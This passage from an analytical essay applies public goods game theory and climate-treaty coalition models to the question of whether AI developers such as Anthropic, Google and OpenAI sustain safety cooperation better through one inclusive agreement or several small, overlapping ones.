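Cooperation therefore spreads only if the visible return, *r*(*M* − *N*)/(*M* − 1), is above 1. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for a standard public goods game in which players form random groups. The exact expression for *K* in the supplement to the 2020 model has further terms for the effect of outsiders, but these vanish when everyone participates.

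With 100 players in groups of five, the fraction is 95/99, so a private marginal return of 1.5 appears to be 1.44 and almost none of it is hidden. Group size matters far more with six developers. The table assumes a private marginal return of 1.5, a cost of 1 per unit and no running cost. It also assumes that each member's share of the benefit stays the same as the group shrinks, which is reasonable for knowledge that several companies can use at once.

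| Coalition size | Chance that a given rival is in a different coalition | Visible return | Private return needed for cooperation to spread | Average net result per coalition if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0 | no return is enough | 8 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.9 | 1.67 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2 |

Only pairs pass the test, though trios narrowly miss and would pass if the private return were 1.7. The final column shows what developers in pairs give up for better information, since each unit of work helps one partner instead of five. Their average of 2 is better than the 0 that imitators end up with in a group of six, but well below the 8 that informed developers would get in a group of that size.

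The calculation also requires many coalitions. Six developers form fifteen pairs, and each developer belongs to five of them. With coalitions of three, at least ten are needed for every two developers to share the same number of coalitions. The total running costs are a separate problem, which the average payoffs don't show.

In the three trios from the first section, ABC, CDE and EFA, a lone contributor's relative success depends on whether it belongs to one coalition or two. If only B contributes, it ends with 0.5. A and C each get 1.5 from one of their two coalitions and nothing from the other, for an average of 0.75, and D, E and F get nothing. The five defectors average 0.3, so B does better than they do by 0.2. If only A contributes, it also ends with 0.5, but B and F have no other coalition and get 1.5 each, while C and E average 0.75 and D gets nothing. The defectors now average 0.9,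 so A does worse by 0.4. The two comparisons average to the same shortfall of 0.1 as in the table, but here the shortfall falls on the developers that link the coalitions, which are the ones an overlapping structure needs most.

The formula also shows why nesting is a weakness. Two companies learn from comparing themselves only if one belongs to a coalition that the other does not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to every arrangement in the previous section's first table, so based on those agreements alone, an imitator comparing any two of them would see only the disadvantage of contributing. The mutual testing by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which did not include Google, is more informative for such comparisons than another agreement among all three.

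### Overlap reveals gains but does not create them

Since (*M* − *N*)/(*M* − 1) is never more than 1, the visible return cannot exceed the private one. With the return of 0.5 from the first section's original example, an imitator in a pair would see only 0.4. It would stop contributing, which would be in its own interest. When the private marginal return is below 1, cooperation fails in every coalition structure the model allows. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise warn that coalition structure cannot guarantee success, because players cannot discover an incentive that does not exist.

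This limit comes partly from how players copy one another. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph*, modelled public goods games in overlapping groups and tried five rules for copying members of one's own groups. More overlap lowered the return that cooperation needed. When players compared themselves with one fellow member at a time, as in the 2020 model, the private return still had to be above 1. Cooperation needed a significantly lower return when players first picked a successful group and then copied one of its members, regardless of how well that member was doing.

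A developer might notice that companies in a certain alliance have fewer security incidents and adopt the alliance's usual practices, without asking which members free-ride. But it would have to judge the alliance's success, and AI developers currently publish much more about themselves than about what their alliances achieve.

### How coalitions grow, and what the simulations found

In the table above, the size of the coalitions is fixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead let coalitions grow as more players join, using a rule from an earlier model of theirs about co-benefits. If *y* is the fraction of all players who are members, the size of a coalition is

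$$N(y) = Z\,\min\{\,y,\; g+(1-g)\,y^{\alpha}\,\}$$

Here *g* is the minimum coalition size as a fraction of the population, and α controls how tightly the rule restricts growth. At α = 1, all members are in one coalition. Higher values of α keep coalitions small until participation is high.

The simulations use 100 players and a minimum coalition size of five. With half the players participating, the rule gives coalitions of 50 at α = 1, about 29 at α = 2 and about 8 at α = 5. Putting these sizes into the formula for the visible return shows what private return cooperation needs in order to spread:

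| α | Coalition size, 50 members | Private return needed | Coalition size, 90 members | Private return needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | no return is enough | 90 | no return is enough |
| 2 | 29 | 2.3 | 82 | 11 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.2 | 61 | 3.1 |

When all 100 players have joined, *N* is 100 for every value of α. The coalitions have grown back into one and the whole return is hidden again, so success is self-limiting under this rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that multiple coalitions may allow a single, inclusive and more cooperative regime to evolve, but their proof implies that imitators would not sustain it. By then, its members would need to have learned the payoffs or found another reason to contribute.

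If six developers all took part, the rule would produce one coalition of six for any α. The pairs or trios in the earlier table would form only if somebody capped the size of the agreements.

In the simulations, half of each coalition's benefit is a club good, and the contribution and running cost are each 1. The benefit ranges from 0 to 100 and rises steeply when about three-quarters of the members contribute. Players also occasionally change strategy at random, so the population can't get permanently stuck.

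With a single coalition, nearly everyone is outside it most of the time, and the little cooperation that occurs comes from the random changes. As α rises, both participation and the share of members who cooperate increase. At an intermediate α, they oscillate less and less until they settle at a stable point with high participation. At a higher α, they settle there directly. Even then, Vasconcelos and colleagues report rare collapses in cooperation, followed by recovery.

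These results probably overstate the effect of information. The benefit depends on the proportion of a coalition's members who contribute, and its maximum is the same for coalitions of any size. Four contributors in a coalition of five produce a benefit of about 99, and so do forty in a coalition of fifty. The smaller coalition therefore needs only a tenth as many contributors to get the same benefit, regardless of how much information its members have.

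Congestion might matter too, but the published list of settings omits the two congestion exponents. If both were 1, each member of a fully cooperative coalition of fifty would receive 1.5 and give up 2, leaving even informed players worse off. If both were 0, each member would receive 100. However, in the supplement to the 2019 preprint by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the information effect remains when group size is held constant and the population varies. The collapse of the single coalition also doesn't depend on any of these settings. The simulations are good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size.

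Vasconcelos and colleagues see small coalitions mainly as a way to get started where no working inclusive agreement exists. They do not recommend breaking up an inclusive agreement that already works, and they say the benefits of small coalitions need weighing against the inefficiency of running several at once.

### Who receives the public good?

Oddly, each member's payoff in the equations depends on *B* only for its own coalitions, for both the public and club shares of the benefit. The supplement uses the same payoffs. So if two developers form a coalition and produce a public good, a developer in no coalition receives some of it, but a developer that belongs only to other coalitions gets nothing from it.

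A real public good, such as a published method for detecting deception in AI models, would reach A, B and C alike. The public part of the benefit is then the same for a cooperator and a defector, and it cancels when they compare results, just as it does in a single coalition. Only the club good remains visible, and the condition for cooperation to spread becomes

$$r_{\text{club}}\,\frac{M-N}{M-1} > 1$$

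where *r*<sub>club</sub> is the part of the private marginal return that comes through the club good.

For six developers with a private return of 1.5, half of it from the club good, the visible return in pairs falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Pairs no longer pass the test, because they would need a club return of at least 1.25. Trios would need at least 1.67. If all safety work were a pure public good, the visible return would be 0 in every structure, so developers would learn nothing from overlap.

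This matters because Vasconcelos and colleagues present their result as holding for any degree of excludability. That is defensible for the choice between cooperating and defecting if one accepts their payoffs, but their model needs a club good for another reason. The average member's advantage over the average outsider is

$$\bar{B}\,\frac{e}{N^{\theta'}} - xc - c_c$$

where *B̄* is the average benefit a coalition produces and *x* is the fraction of members who cooperate. The public share does not appear, because outsiders get it too. If *e* is 0, members only pay costs that outsiders avoid, and they leave.

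The two versions of the paper differ on whether having several coalitions helps players see the public part of what they gain by joining. The 2019 preprint says it does not. The published version says it does, but the participation equation in its methods section still has no term for the public share, so the preprint's reading fits the equation better. Both versions leave open whether several coalitions would keep their advantage once the excludable benefits ran out.

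### Is the work in each coalition separate?

The model averages each player's payoffs over its coalitions, which can leave a lone contributor to safety better off than its partners. Suppose A is the only contributor among six developers that have formed all fifteen pairs. In the model, A does a separate piece of work in each of its five pairs. It spends 5 and gets back 7.5, a net gain of 2.5, or 0.5 per coalition. Each partner receives 1.5 from its coalition with A and nothing from its other four, for an average of 0.3. Imitators copy A because its average is higher.

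Now suppose A writes a single jailbreak warning and sends it to all five partners. It spends 1 and gets 1.5 back, a net gain of 0.5. Each partner also has full use of the warning and gains 1.5 at no cost, so A ends up 1 behind each of them. The five pairs are now in effect a single coalition, and A's return on its contribution is hidden again.

Overlap can therefore reveal something only if the benefit of a contribution stays within the coalition it was made for. This condition fits warnings and research results poorly, because they are easy to pass on. It fits mutual testing better, since an evaluation of one company's model is of limited use to another company. But the tester also gets limited use from it, so the private marginal return may well be below 1 unless the partner tests something in return.

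If all developers had the same number of memberships, comparing total payoffs would give the same result as comparing averages, because each total would be the average multiplied by the same number. When memberships are unequal, totals are misleading. In the three trios ABC, CDE and EFA, with a return of 1.5, suppose that everyone except B contributes. A gets a total of 5.5 from two coalitions and B gets 3 from one. If instead A is the only defector, A gets 6 and B gets 2. A gets more than B in both cases because A has a second membership, but an imitator would attribute the difference to A's conduct.

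### Consistent players and identical games

Vasconcelos and colleagues say two other assumptions are essential. The first is that a player behaves the same way in all its coalitions. They argue that concern for reputation could make players consistent if they recognise that the coalitions share a goal. The assumption would fail if players' conduct was not public.

Both problems exist among AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchanges hide which members cooperate. Meta belongs to the Forum but refused to sign the EU code, so a rival looking at Meta's results could not easily tell which strategy had produced them.

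The second assumption is that all coalitions play the same game. Suppose one coalition exchanges warnings with a private return of 2, and another does joint research with a private return of 0.5. Contributors would do well in the first and badly in the second. An imitator that saw only averages might copy contributors in general and lose money on research, or copy defectors and miss the gains from exchanging warnings. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect real coalitions to differ, but suggest that players with little information may go by an overall impression of the benefits, which would make the games seem more alike. Companies may behave this way, but an overall impression would not tell them which coalition deserves their effort.

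### Does the overlap itself matter?

Parallel coalitions, which share no members, help show whether overlap is necessary or small groups are enough. Suppose A is the only contributor in ABC, DEF is a separate coalition, and the private return is again 1.5. A ends with 0.5, B and C with 1.5 each, and the other three with nothing. The five defectors average 0.6, so A is behind by 0.1, the same shortfall as for overlapping trios in the first table above.

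In the linear case, a developer that can compare itself with every rival learns as much on average from two parallel trios as from twenty overlapping ones. The memberships also don't have to be simultaneous, because the equations give the same average payoff for a developer that belongs to one trio at a time and changes partners often before reconsidering its strategy. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they attribute the effect to experience of different configurations, which polycentric governance is one way to provide.

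Cooperation depends on how much the players one works with differ from the players one learns from. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011) found the same in simulations, where cooperators could survive at lower returns the more those two groups differed.

Overlap becomes important when a developer can see only its own partners' results. In parallel coalitions, if A contributed alone, it would compare itself only with B and C, and both would always be ahead of it by the full cost of 1. In ABC, CDE and EFA, a lone contribution by B leaves it only 0.25 behind A and C, because each of them also belongs to a second coalition to which nobody contributes. The comparison still discourages B, but B can now see half of its return. This supports the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that decentralisation without overlap may not be enough, although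 they did not model fixed parallel coalitions. AI developers can see some of what their rivals do, such as product launches and publicised break-ins. They presumably know more about the safety work of companies they cooperate with, so overlap probably helps them beyond the effect of small groups.

### What if players remember?

The collapse of the single coalition also depends on players having no memory. Bergin and Bernhardt (2006), in *Cooperation through Imitation*, studied players who choose whichever action has had the best average payoff over several past rounds. Players with short memories compete destructively because they see only who is currently ahead. If their memories are long enough, they can see that everyone did better before the competition began. In a broad class of games, a single group of players with such long memories ends up spending most of its time at the best outcome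 available when everyone acts alike.

In the six-developer game, for example, suppose a unit of safety work is worth 9 in total, and all six developers have contributed for three rounds and received 8 each time. In the fourth round, one holds back and gets 7.5, while the others get 6.5. Developers that remember only the last round will copy the free-rider. Those that remember all four will continue to contribute, because contributing has averaged 7.6, which is more than the free-rider got.

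Memory can help even when a unit is worth 3 and the private marginal return is only 0.5. A free-rider then gets 2.5, more than the 2 that anyone got by contributing, so all six hold back in the next round and get nothing. The average payoff from holding back drops to 1.25, so the developers return to contributing. They don't need overlapping coalitions or knowledge of the payoff equations, but they do need a record of what everyone did and how it turned out. They also need past results to remain a good guide, and the return on a kind of safety work may change with each new generation of models.

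## Do several agreements still do better when developers know the payoffs?

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the benefit of several coalitions to information that players who know the payoffs already have. Developers who know the payoffs will contribute without an agreement if their private marginal return is above 1. Several agreements can therefore help them only when that return is below 1, and only through something other than information.

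Economists have studied a very similar problem in climate treaties since the early 1990s. No world government can make a country sign a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer being in it. The models below describe countries that cut emissions, but the same arithmetic applies to developers that contribute safety work.

### When is an agreement stable?

In the standard model, each player first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then jointly choose the contributions that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these two conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

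Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and Scott Barrett in 1994 used this model and concluded that, without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join an agreement.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a simple example that shows why. Suppose that *x* units of work cost a developer *x*²/2, and that each unit is worth 1 to every other developer. (Work that a developer would do anyway, for its own benefit, doesn't count.) The members of an agreement of size *m* do best as a group if each contributes *m* − 1 units, one for every fellow member that benefits. A member then receives (*m* − 1)² from the others and pays half of that. If it leaves, the remaining *m* − 1 members cut their contributions to *m* − 2 each, which the leaver enjoys for nothing. Staying is worthwhile only if

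$$\frac{(m-1)^2}{2} \ge (m-1)(m-2), \quad\text{that is, if } m \le 3$$

In an agreement of six, a member earns 12.5 by staying and 20 by leaving. In a trio, a member earns 2 either way, so it has no reason to leave. Large agreements fail because each member has to contribute so much. Each of the six would contribute 5 units, compared with 2 in a trio, and the cost rises with the square of the contribution.

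### Two trios instead of one

If a stable agreement can have only three members, the other three developers could form a second one. *International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries* (Hagen and Eisenack, 2014) compares one agreement with two parallel ones. In the simplest version of its model, each player contributes either one unit or nothing, and each unit adds the same benefit regardless of how many have already been contributed.

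In an example with six identical developers, each unit contributed is worth 1 to every developer and costs its producer 2.5. The private marginal return is 0.4, so no developer contributes on its own. An agreement between two doesn't help, because a unit is worth only 2 to the pair. In an agreement among three, each unit is worth 3 to the members together, so all three contribute.

| Arrangement | Contributors | Net result for a contributor | Net result for an outsider | What a member gets if it leaves |
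|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agreement of six | 6 | 3.5 | – | 5 |
| One agreement of three | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Two agreements of three | 6 | 3.5 | – | 3 |

A member that leaves the agreement of six loses only the benefit of its own unit, because the remaining five still find it worthwhile to contribute. If a member leaves a trio, the other two stop contributing. The leaver then gets nothing if there was only one trio, and if there were two, it gets 3 from the other trio, which is less than the 3.5 it had. So nobody leaves either trio, all six developers contribute, and the result is the same as an inclusive agreement would achieve if it could hold together.

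This doubling depends on the cost of contributing. A stable agreement has just enough members to make contributing worthwhile. At a cost of 1.5, that is two members, and three pairs would cover all six developers. At 3.5, it is four, and the remaining two developers are too few to form their own agreement, so allowing a second one changes nothing. At 5.5, all six are needed, and the inclusive agreement becomes stable but gives each member a gain of only 0.5. Barrett also found that large agreements hold when there is little to gain from them.

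### When each further contribution is worth less

Hagen and Eisenack also consider benefits that shrink as contributions accumulate, and here the advantage of two agreements disappears. Suppose a unit costs 1.5. The first unit is worth 0.94 to each developer, the second 0.81, the third 0.69, and so on down to 0.31 for the sixth. (These values come from their benefit formula with one convenient choice of its parameter.)

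Developers A and B, as a pair, value the first unit at 1.88 and the second at 1.63, so they provide both. A third unit would be worth only 1.38 to any pair. If C and D form a second agreement, they contribute nothing because the two units they would have wanted already exist. Hagen and Eisenack call such an agreement a "pseudo-agreement" because its members behave like outsiders. All six developers together would want six units, since even the last is worth 1.88 to the group, but they get two whether one pair forms an agreement or three pairs do.

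The idle pair can also undermine the active one. A earns 0.25 by staying with B. If A leaves, B stops too, but C and D then have a reason to provide two units, and A gets 1.75 without contributing. A would stay only if nobody was ready to take over.

*Climate Clubs Versus Single Coalitions* (2019), the published version of Hagen and Eisenack's paper, reaches a stronger conclusion: several stable coalitions cannot coexist when each further cut in emissions brings a smaller benefit at a constant cost. They can coexist, and do reduce emissions, when each further cut brings the same benefit but costs more. When each further cut brings a smaller benefit and also costs more, several coalitions can still help.

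In *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, Osmani and Tol (2006) extended Barrett's model to two agreements among ten countries and calculated the results when the cost and benefit curves both bend. The ratio in the left-hand column compares how steeply the cost of contributing rises with how steeply the benefit falls off.

| Cost ratio | Members of a single agreement | Members of two agreements | Change in total contributions | Change in total net benefit |
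|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 5 | 5 and 2 | +0.02% | −0.05% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 and 2 | −0.4% | −0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 and 2 | none | none |
| 0.83 | 3 | 3 and 2 | +1.2% | +0.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 and 2 | +34% | +26% |

A second agreement does very little harm when the cost of contributing is low and a lot of good when it is high. The harm arises because, at the lowest ratio, the two countries in the second agreement cut their contributions from 7.7 to 5.5 when they form it. They decide before the outsiders do, and they know that outsiders will contribute more if members contribute less. So an agreement can help its members coordinate on contributing less.

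The large gain at the bottom of the table is still small compared with what full cooperation would achieve. Contributions rise from 16.1 to 21.6, but the countries would contribute 14.3 with no agreement and 62.5 with full cooperation, so two agreements close about 15% of that gap. The gain also shrinks as the number of countries grows, to an 18% increase in contributions with twenty countries and 1% with a hundred. This pattern is at least favourable for a group of only six developers.

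### Which benefit curve fits safety work?

Some safety work clearly has diminishing returns. If two coalitions each develop a test for the same dangerous capability, the second test adds a little confidence and not much else. Repeating a research result that somebody has already published is worth almost nothing. Two coalitions working on the same problem would then be like the pairs above, where one has a strong reason to wait for the other.

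Fixing vulnerabilities looks more like the constant case. A warning about one jailbreak doesn't make a warning about a different jailbreak less useful, and jailbreaks seem plentiful. Each fix might even be worth more as others are made, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Fixing nine vulnerabilities out of ten may achieve little until somebody fixes the tenth.

The difference therefore depends less on the kind of work than on whether coalitions duplicate each other's work or add to it. If two coalitions divide the problems, with one working on biological misuse and the other on agents that break out of test environments, each faces its own curve and cannot easily wait for the other to do its work. If they share an agenda, each can easily leave the work to the other. This is a reason to doubt that the planned Standards Authority and the Frontier Model Forum would add much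 to each other if both ended up writing the same kinds of tests.

Several agreements also have an advantage over one when each further contribution to safety costs more than the last, even if the added benefits shrink somewhat. A developer's first few warnings cost almost nothing, because its security staff have already found the problem, while a large research programme takes engineers away from products. Nobody has measured how these costs and benefits change for AI safety, so Hagen and Eisenack's results help developers more with what to look for than with deciding what to do.

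### What would the other five do?

All these results assume, as the standard model does, that a developer leaving an agreement of six expects the other five to stay. But with a cost of 2.5, an agreement of five is itself unstable, because each member earns 2.5 and would do better by leaving too. The same is true of an agreement of four, so the departures would end only at three. The first developer to leave would then get 3, less than the 3.5 it earned in the agreement of six. A developer that thinks this far ahead stays, and the inclusive agreement holds.

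| What the leaver expects | Net result of leaving | Does the agreement of six hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The other five carry on | 5 | no |
| Others leave until the agreement is stable | 3 | yes |
| Everyone stops contributing | 0 | yes |

So two trios beat one inclusive agreement only under the most optimistic expectation about the people left behind. Grabisch and colleagues point out more generally that the small coalitions in this literature result entirely from how stability is defined. A rival branch of the theory assumes that any departure destroys the agreement and predicts that everyone will join.

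Economists call players farsighted if they anticipate these chain reactions. In Harstad's example with rising costs, farsighted players who can leave but not return sustain agreements of 3, 5, 8 or 13 members. Six developers would form an agreement of five and leave one out. Those five would contribute 20 units in total, compared with 12 from two agreements of three, so one large agreement can do better than two small ones when developers are farsighted.

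Farsightedness doesn't always lead to a single agreement. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, put farsighted countries into a model of the world economy and its climate. Countries could break away alone or in groups, provided the breakaway would itself last. Several coalitions of different sizes formed side by side, and they were much larger than the standard definition of stability allows.

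Breakaway groups matter for AI developers because the strongest companies may prefer to cooperate only with each other. Nax and Norman (2011), in *Leading the Way*, model countries that share energy technology. A worldwide agreement can fail even when no country wants to leave on its own, because a few countries with advanced technology would rather share it only among themselves. Nax and Norman propose that similar countries start in small clubs. As the clubs improve their members' technology, larger agreements that would have failed at first become possible. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have begun in roughly this way with the Standards Authority. It is less certain that they will later want to admit the others, since in the model larger clubs form only if their members gain from the expansion.

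The conditions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have added to their safety frameworks hint at what developers expect of their rivals. Companies that write such conditions are telling one another that they will not simply carry on as before if a rival leaves. This makes leaving less attractive and helps large agreements, as long as nobody leaves by mistake or misreads what a rival is doing.

### Keeping the promise after joining

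The two-stage models make joining voluntary but assume away a more basic problem, that members may not do what the agreement requires. In the two trios, a developer that leaves openly gets 3, while one that stays and secretly contributes nothing gets 5 because the other five don't know. Harstad points out that compliance may be harder to achieve than participation for this reason.

In a repeated game, members can respond to a breach in later rounds. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) uses such a game to compare two regional agreements with a single global treaty. Two agreements could sustain more cooperating parties, and could make some better off without making any worse off. The number of signatories can double, according to a later paper, *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*.

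Asheim and colleagues rely on a rule called penance. A member that breaks its promise must contribute in the next round while the other members of its own agreement withhold theirs, and then cooperation resumes. The threat is credible only if the punishers also have no wish to skip the punishment.

This works for the two trios in the example. If A breaks its promise, it gets 5 instead of 3.5 in that round, a gain of 1.5. In the next round it contributes alone in its trio and gets 1.5 instead of 3.5, a loss of 2. A gains nothing overall from the breach if it values the next round at 75% or more of the current one. B and C each get 4 during the punishment, 3 from the other trio and 1 from A, which is more than their usual 3.5, so they are willing to carry it out. If all six were in one agreement, the five punishers would each get only 1, from A's contribution. A would know that they would do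 much better by forgiving it at once.

Small agreements also make punishment less destructive. In the example, contributions fall from six units to four for a round when a trio punishes a member, and to one when the whole group does. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* similarly argues that only fellow members should punish. This is especially useful if breaches can happen by accident.

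But the result reverses if the six developers can credibly threaten to end all cooperation for good. A member of the inclusive agreement would then compare 3.5 in every round with 5 once and nothing afterwards. It would comply even if it valued the next round at only 30% of the current one. In Harstad's model too, a larger agreement makes compliance easier for a given contribution, because each member has more to lose. So the advantage of trios depends on developers being inclined to forgive. They may well be, since the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 did not end their cooperation on testing.

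These results also concern retaliation, which this reference counts as enforcement. Members can retaliate only if they notice a breach. Under the penance rule, even a developer that cared about the next round as much as the current one would cheat unless its partners detected at least three in four breaches. That standard is hard to meet for safety sharing, because if a company finds a serious jailbreak and tells nobody, its partners have no way of knowing it had anything to share.

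### Few deep promises or many shallow ones

Asking less of members is another way to keep a large agreement together. Economists describe this as a choice between narrow but deep agreements and broad but shallow ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 ended up binding 37 countries to emission cuts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and has 195 signatories.

In Harstad's example, members of a deep agreement give every other member's gains the same weight as their own, while members of a shallower one give those gains a smaller weight, *w*. Each member of the shallower agreement then contributes *w*(*m* − 1), and the largest stable agreement grows to 1 + 2/*w* members. With *w* at 0.4, all six developers can join.

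| Arrangement | Units from each member | Net result for a member | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deep trio | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Two deep trios | 2 | 8 | yes |
| One deep agreement of six | 5 | 12.5 | no |
| One shallow agreement of six | 2 | 8 | yes |

The two deep trios and the one shallow agreement produce exactly the same result. Each member of a trio considers two partners fully, while each member of the agreement of six considers five partners at 40%. Several agreements did better in the previous comparisons partly because the ambition of each agreement was fixed. If developers can adjust that as well, one inclusive agreement does as well as two trios, and it does better with seven developers, since two trios would leave one out.

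Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements Under Partial Cooperation*, model this choice over time. In their model, members build up a public good over a limited period and can leave an agreement whenever they like. Shallow agreements attract more members than deep ones but end sooner. They find that shallow agreements still produce more welfare overall.

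The exception is a group whose members would sign a deep agreement regardless. In the six-developer example, a deep agreement earns each of these committed members 4.5 if four sign, 8 if five sign and 12.5 if all six sign, compared with 8 from the shallow agreement. The three founders of the Standards Authority may be committed, but Meta and Nvidia opposed a stronger body, so a deep agreement doesn't seem to have enough support to do better than the shallow one.

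That makes the White House accord of September 2026 look more sensible than its thin text suggests. But a shallow agreement helps only if members do something they would not have done anyway. In the example, everyone does 2 units of extra work. If an accord only describes what its signatories already do, *w* is zero and wide membership adds no benefit.

### Parallel coalitions are not overlapping ones

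Hagen and Eisenack, Osmani and Tol, and Vosooghi and colleagues all let a player join at most one agreement. Their results therefore support having several parallel agreements, but don't show that the agreements should overlap.

The constant-benefit example suggests that informed developers gain nothing from the overlap itself. Suppose the trios ABC, CDE and EFA each take on a separate piece of work, at the same cost of 2.5 per unit. Together they produce nine units. B, D and F contribute one unit each and end with 6.5, while A, C and E contribute two each and end with 4. This is stable, since A would drop to 3.5 if it left ABC. Every developer does better than the 3.5 it earned from two parallel trios, but only because there is more work. If ABC and DEF each took on two pieces of work instead of one, they would produce twelve units and every developer would earn 7.

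Overlap could still matter if a breach in one agreement led to retaliation in another. A would then risk losing the cooperation of E and F as well as B and C, and might behave better in both trios. Models that allow each player only one agreement cannot represent this effect.

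## How much depends on benefits that only members receive?

In the treaty models, outsiders benefit from each unit of safety work as much as members do, so a developer loses little by leaving an agreement. It loses more if members keep part of the benefit to themselves, which they can do without any power to enforce the agreement.

### How a club good can pay for a public one

Suppose a unit of safety work costs a developer 1 and is worth 0.7 to every developer that can use it, including the one that produced it. No developer would produce it alone. Now suppose *m* developers form a coalition in which each contributes one unit. They publish most of each unit but keep a share *e* for members, as in the 2020 model. A member that leaves saves 1, but it loses the value of its own unit and the withheld part of everyone else's. It stays if

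$$0.7\,[1+e(m-1)] \ge 1$$

In a trio that withholds half of its work, the left side is 1.4, so nobody leaves. Each member ends with 1.1. Each outsider gets 1.05 without contributing, because the club good sustains a coalition that also produces a public good. An outsider would still do better by joining, since a fourth member ends with 1.8, so the coalition grows to include all six developers. A club good favors a large coalition when members can share it without using it up.

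Benefits that only members receive work only if a developer cannot join without contributing. A member that does nothing saves 1, loses only 0.7 and keeps its access to the others' work. Expelling it would be a penalty, which an agreement without enforcement does not allow. Joint research partly avoids this problem because a company that stays away from the work learns little from it, whereas a member can read a mailing list for warnings without contributing to it.

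Hannam, Vasconcelos, Levin and Pacheco, who later built the 2020 model, published one in 2015 that separates the reason to join an agreement from the reason to contribute to it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe two kinds of co-benefit in the 2015 model. Coalition co-benefits go to all members of an agreement, including those that free-ride, while direct co-benefits go to whoever contributes. A developer that fixes a weakness in its own AI model gets a direct co-benefit because its product suffers fewer attacks. In the example above, a direct co-benefit of 0.3 per unit would be enough to make contributing worthwhile without any club.

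Hannam and his co-authors drew on cases from nuclear non-proliferation, cross-border air pollution and trade. Their main example was the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, whose members cut pollutants other than carbon dioxide, such as methane and soot. A country that cuts soot gets cleaner air whatever other countries do.

In *Building blocks*, Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk (2017) found that cooperation could last even when part of the benefit went to outsiders and some players free-rode. They also found that small agreements that multiplied produced more of the public good than one inclusive forum. They present this as a challenge to the traditional view that a club works only if it can exclude outsiders completely.

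The 2015 model used a single benefit curve and does not show why small agreements did better. The cause could have been the direct co-benefits, the size of the groups, or the information that several groups reveal. For developers who already know the payoffs, the co-benefits are the part of the argument that still applies.

A related model in *Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation* (Vasconcelos, 2016) supports the view that members need a benefit that only they receive. Players decide separately whether to sign an agreement and whether to contribute to a public good. Once enough players have signed, the agreement punishes signatories that don't contribute. Even so, players tend not to sign if members get no extra benefit. For a contributor, that benefit has to exceed the cost of signing, so with a public good worth 10 and a signing cost of 0.5, members need a bonus of more than 5%.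 In the simulations, membership stays close to zero for a long and unpredictable time, then grows quickly once it passes a threshold.

### Clubs, pseudo-clubs and penalties

Stewart and colleagues place real agreements on a scale according to how much benefit they can reserve for members. Classic clubs produce something tangible for members only. For example, Canadian oil sands companies share environmental technology with one another royalty-free. Pseudo-clubs offer vaguer benefits, such as a better reputation or a chance to shape future rules. Loose coalitions offer little beyond discussion and shared information, and require little in return.

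The White House accord of September 2026 looks like a pseudo-club. Its signatories gain some reputation and a part in setting standards, but the accord gives them no safety work that outsiders lack. The founders of the planned Standards Authority would have more say over the rules, but Stewart and colleagues warn that this kind of advantage fades once a standard has spread.

*The strength of weakness pseudo clubs in the climate regime* (Green, 2015) examines groups that set standards for measuring and disclosing carbon emissions. These groups attract many members because joining requires little, and they are useful for settling technical questions. But Green finds that they will not limit emissions unless governments add stronger incentives. By the same reasoning, AI developers might agree on a common format for incident reports without ever agreeing on a demanding safeguard.

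The economist William Nordhaus uses "climate club" for an arrangement with much stronger incentives, in which members adopt a common carbon price and put tariffs on imports from countries that stay out. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) finds that without such penalties, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, while small trade penalties can hold together a large coalition with ambitious cuts. Nordhaus has to assume that the countries facing tariffs will not retaliate.

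Nordhaus's result doesn't apply to agreements without enforcement, because his club holds together by harming outsiders. The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be to refuse outsiders something they need, such as cloud computing, but that could break competition law. A less coercive approach is to combine benefits that only members receive with promises that depend on what others do. *Climate Clubs* (British Journal of Political Science, 2017) finds that this can bring broad participation under many conditions, provided that the right enthusiasts start the club and the benefits are large enough to attract reluctant members.

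### Research clubs that overlap

*Overlapping Climate Clubs under Transaction Costs* (Silva and Yamaguchi, 2018) comes closest to a formal model of developers that share safety research in overlapping groups. Its players know the payoffs and, unlike players in the treaty models, can belong to several clubs at once. They face no penalties for staying out.

The model begins with three identical nations that research ways to reduce emissions. A nation that puts in *q* units of effort pays *q*²/2. The reductions are a public good, and a total of *G* is worth *G* − *G*²/2 to every nation. The research is a club good, because a nation's partners can use it in their own work and nobody else can. Nation *i* therefore reduces emissions by

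$$g_i = \frac{q_i + \sum_j q_j}{1+a(n_i-1)}$$

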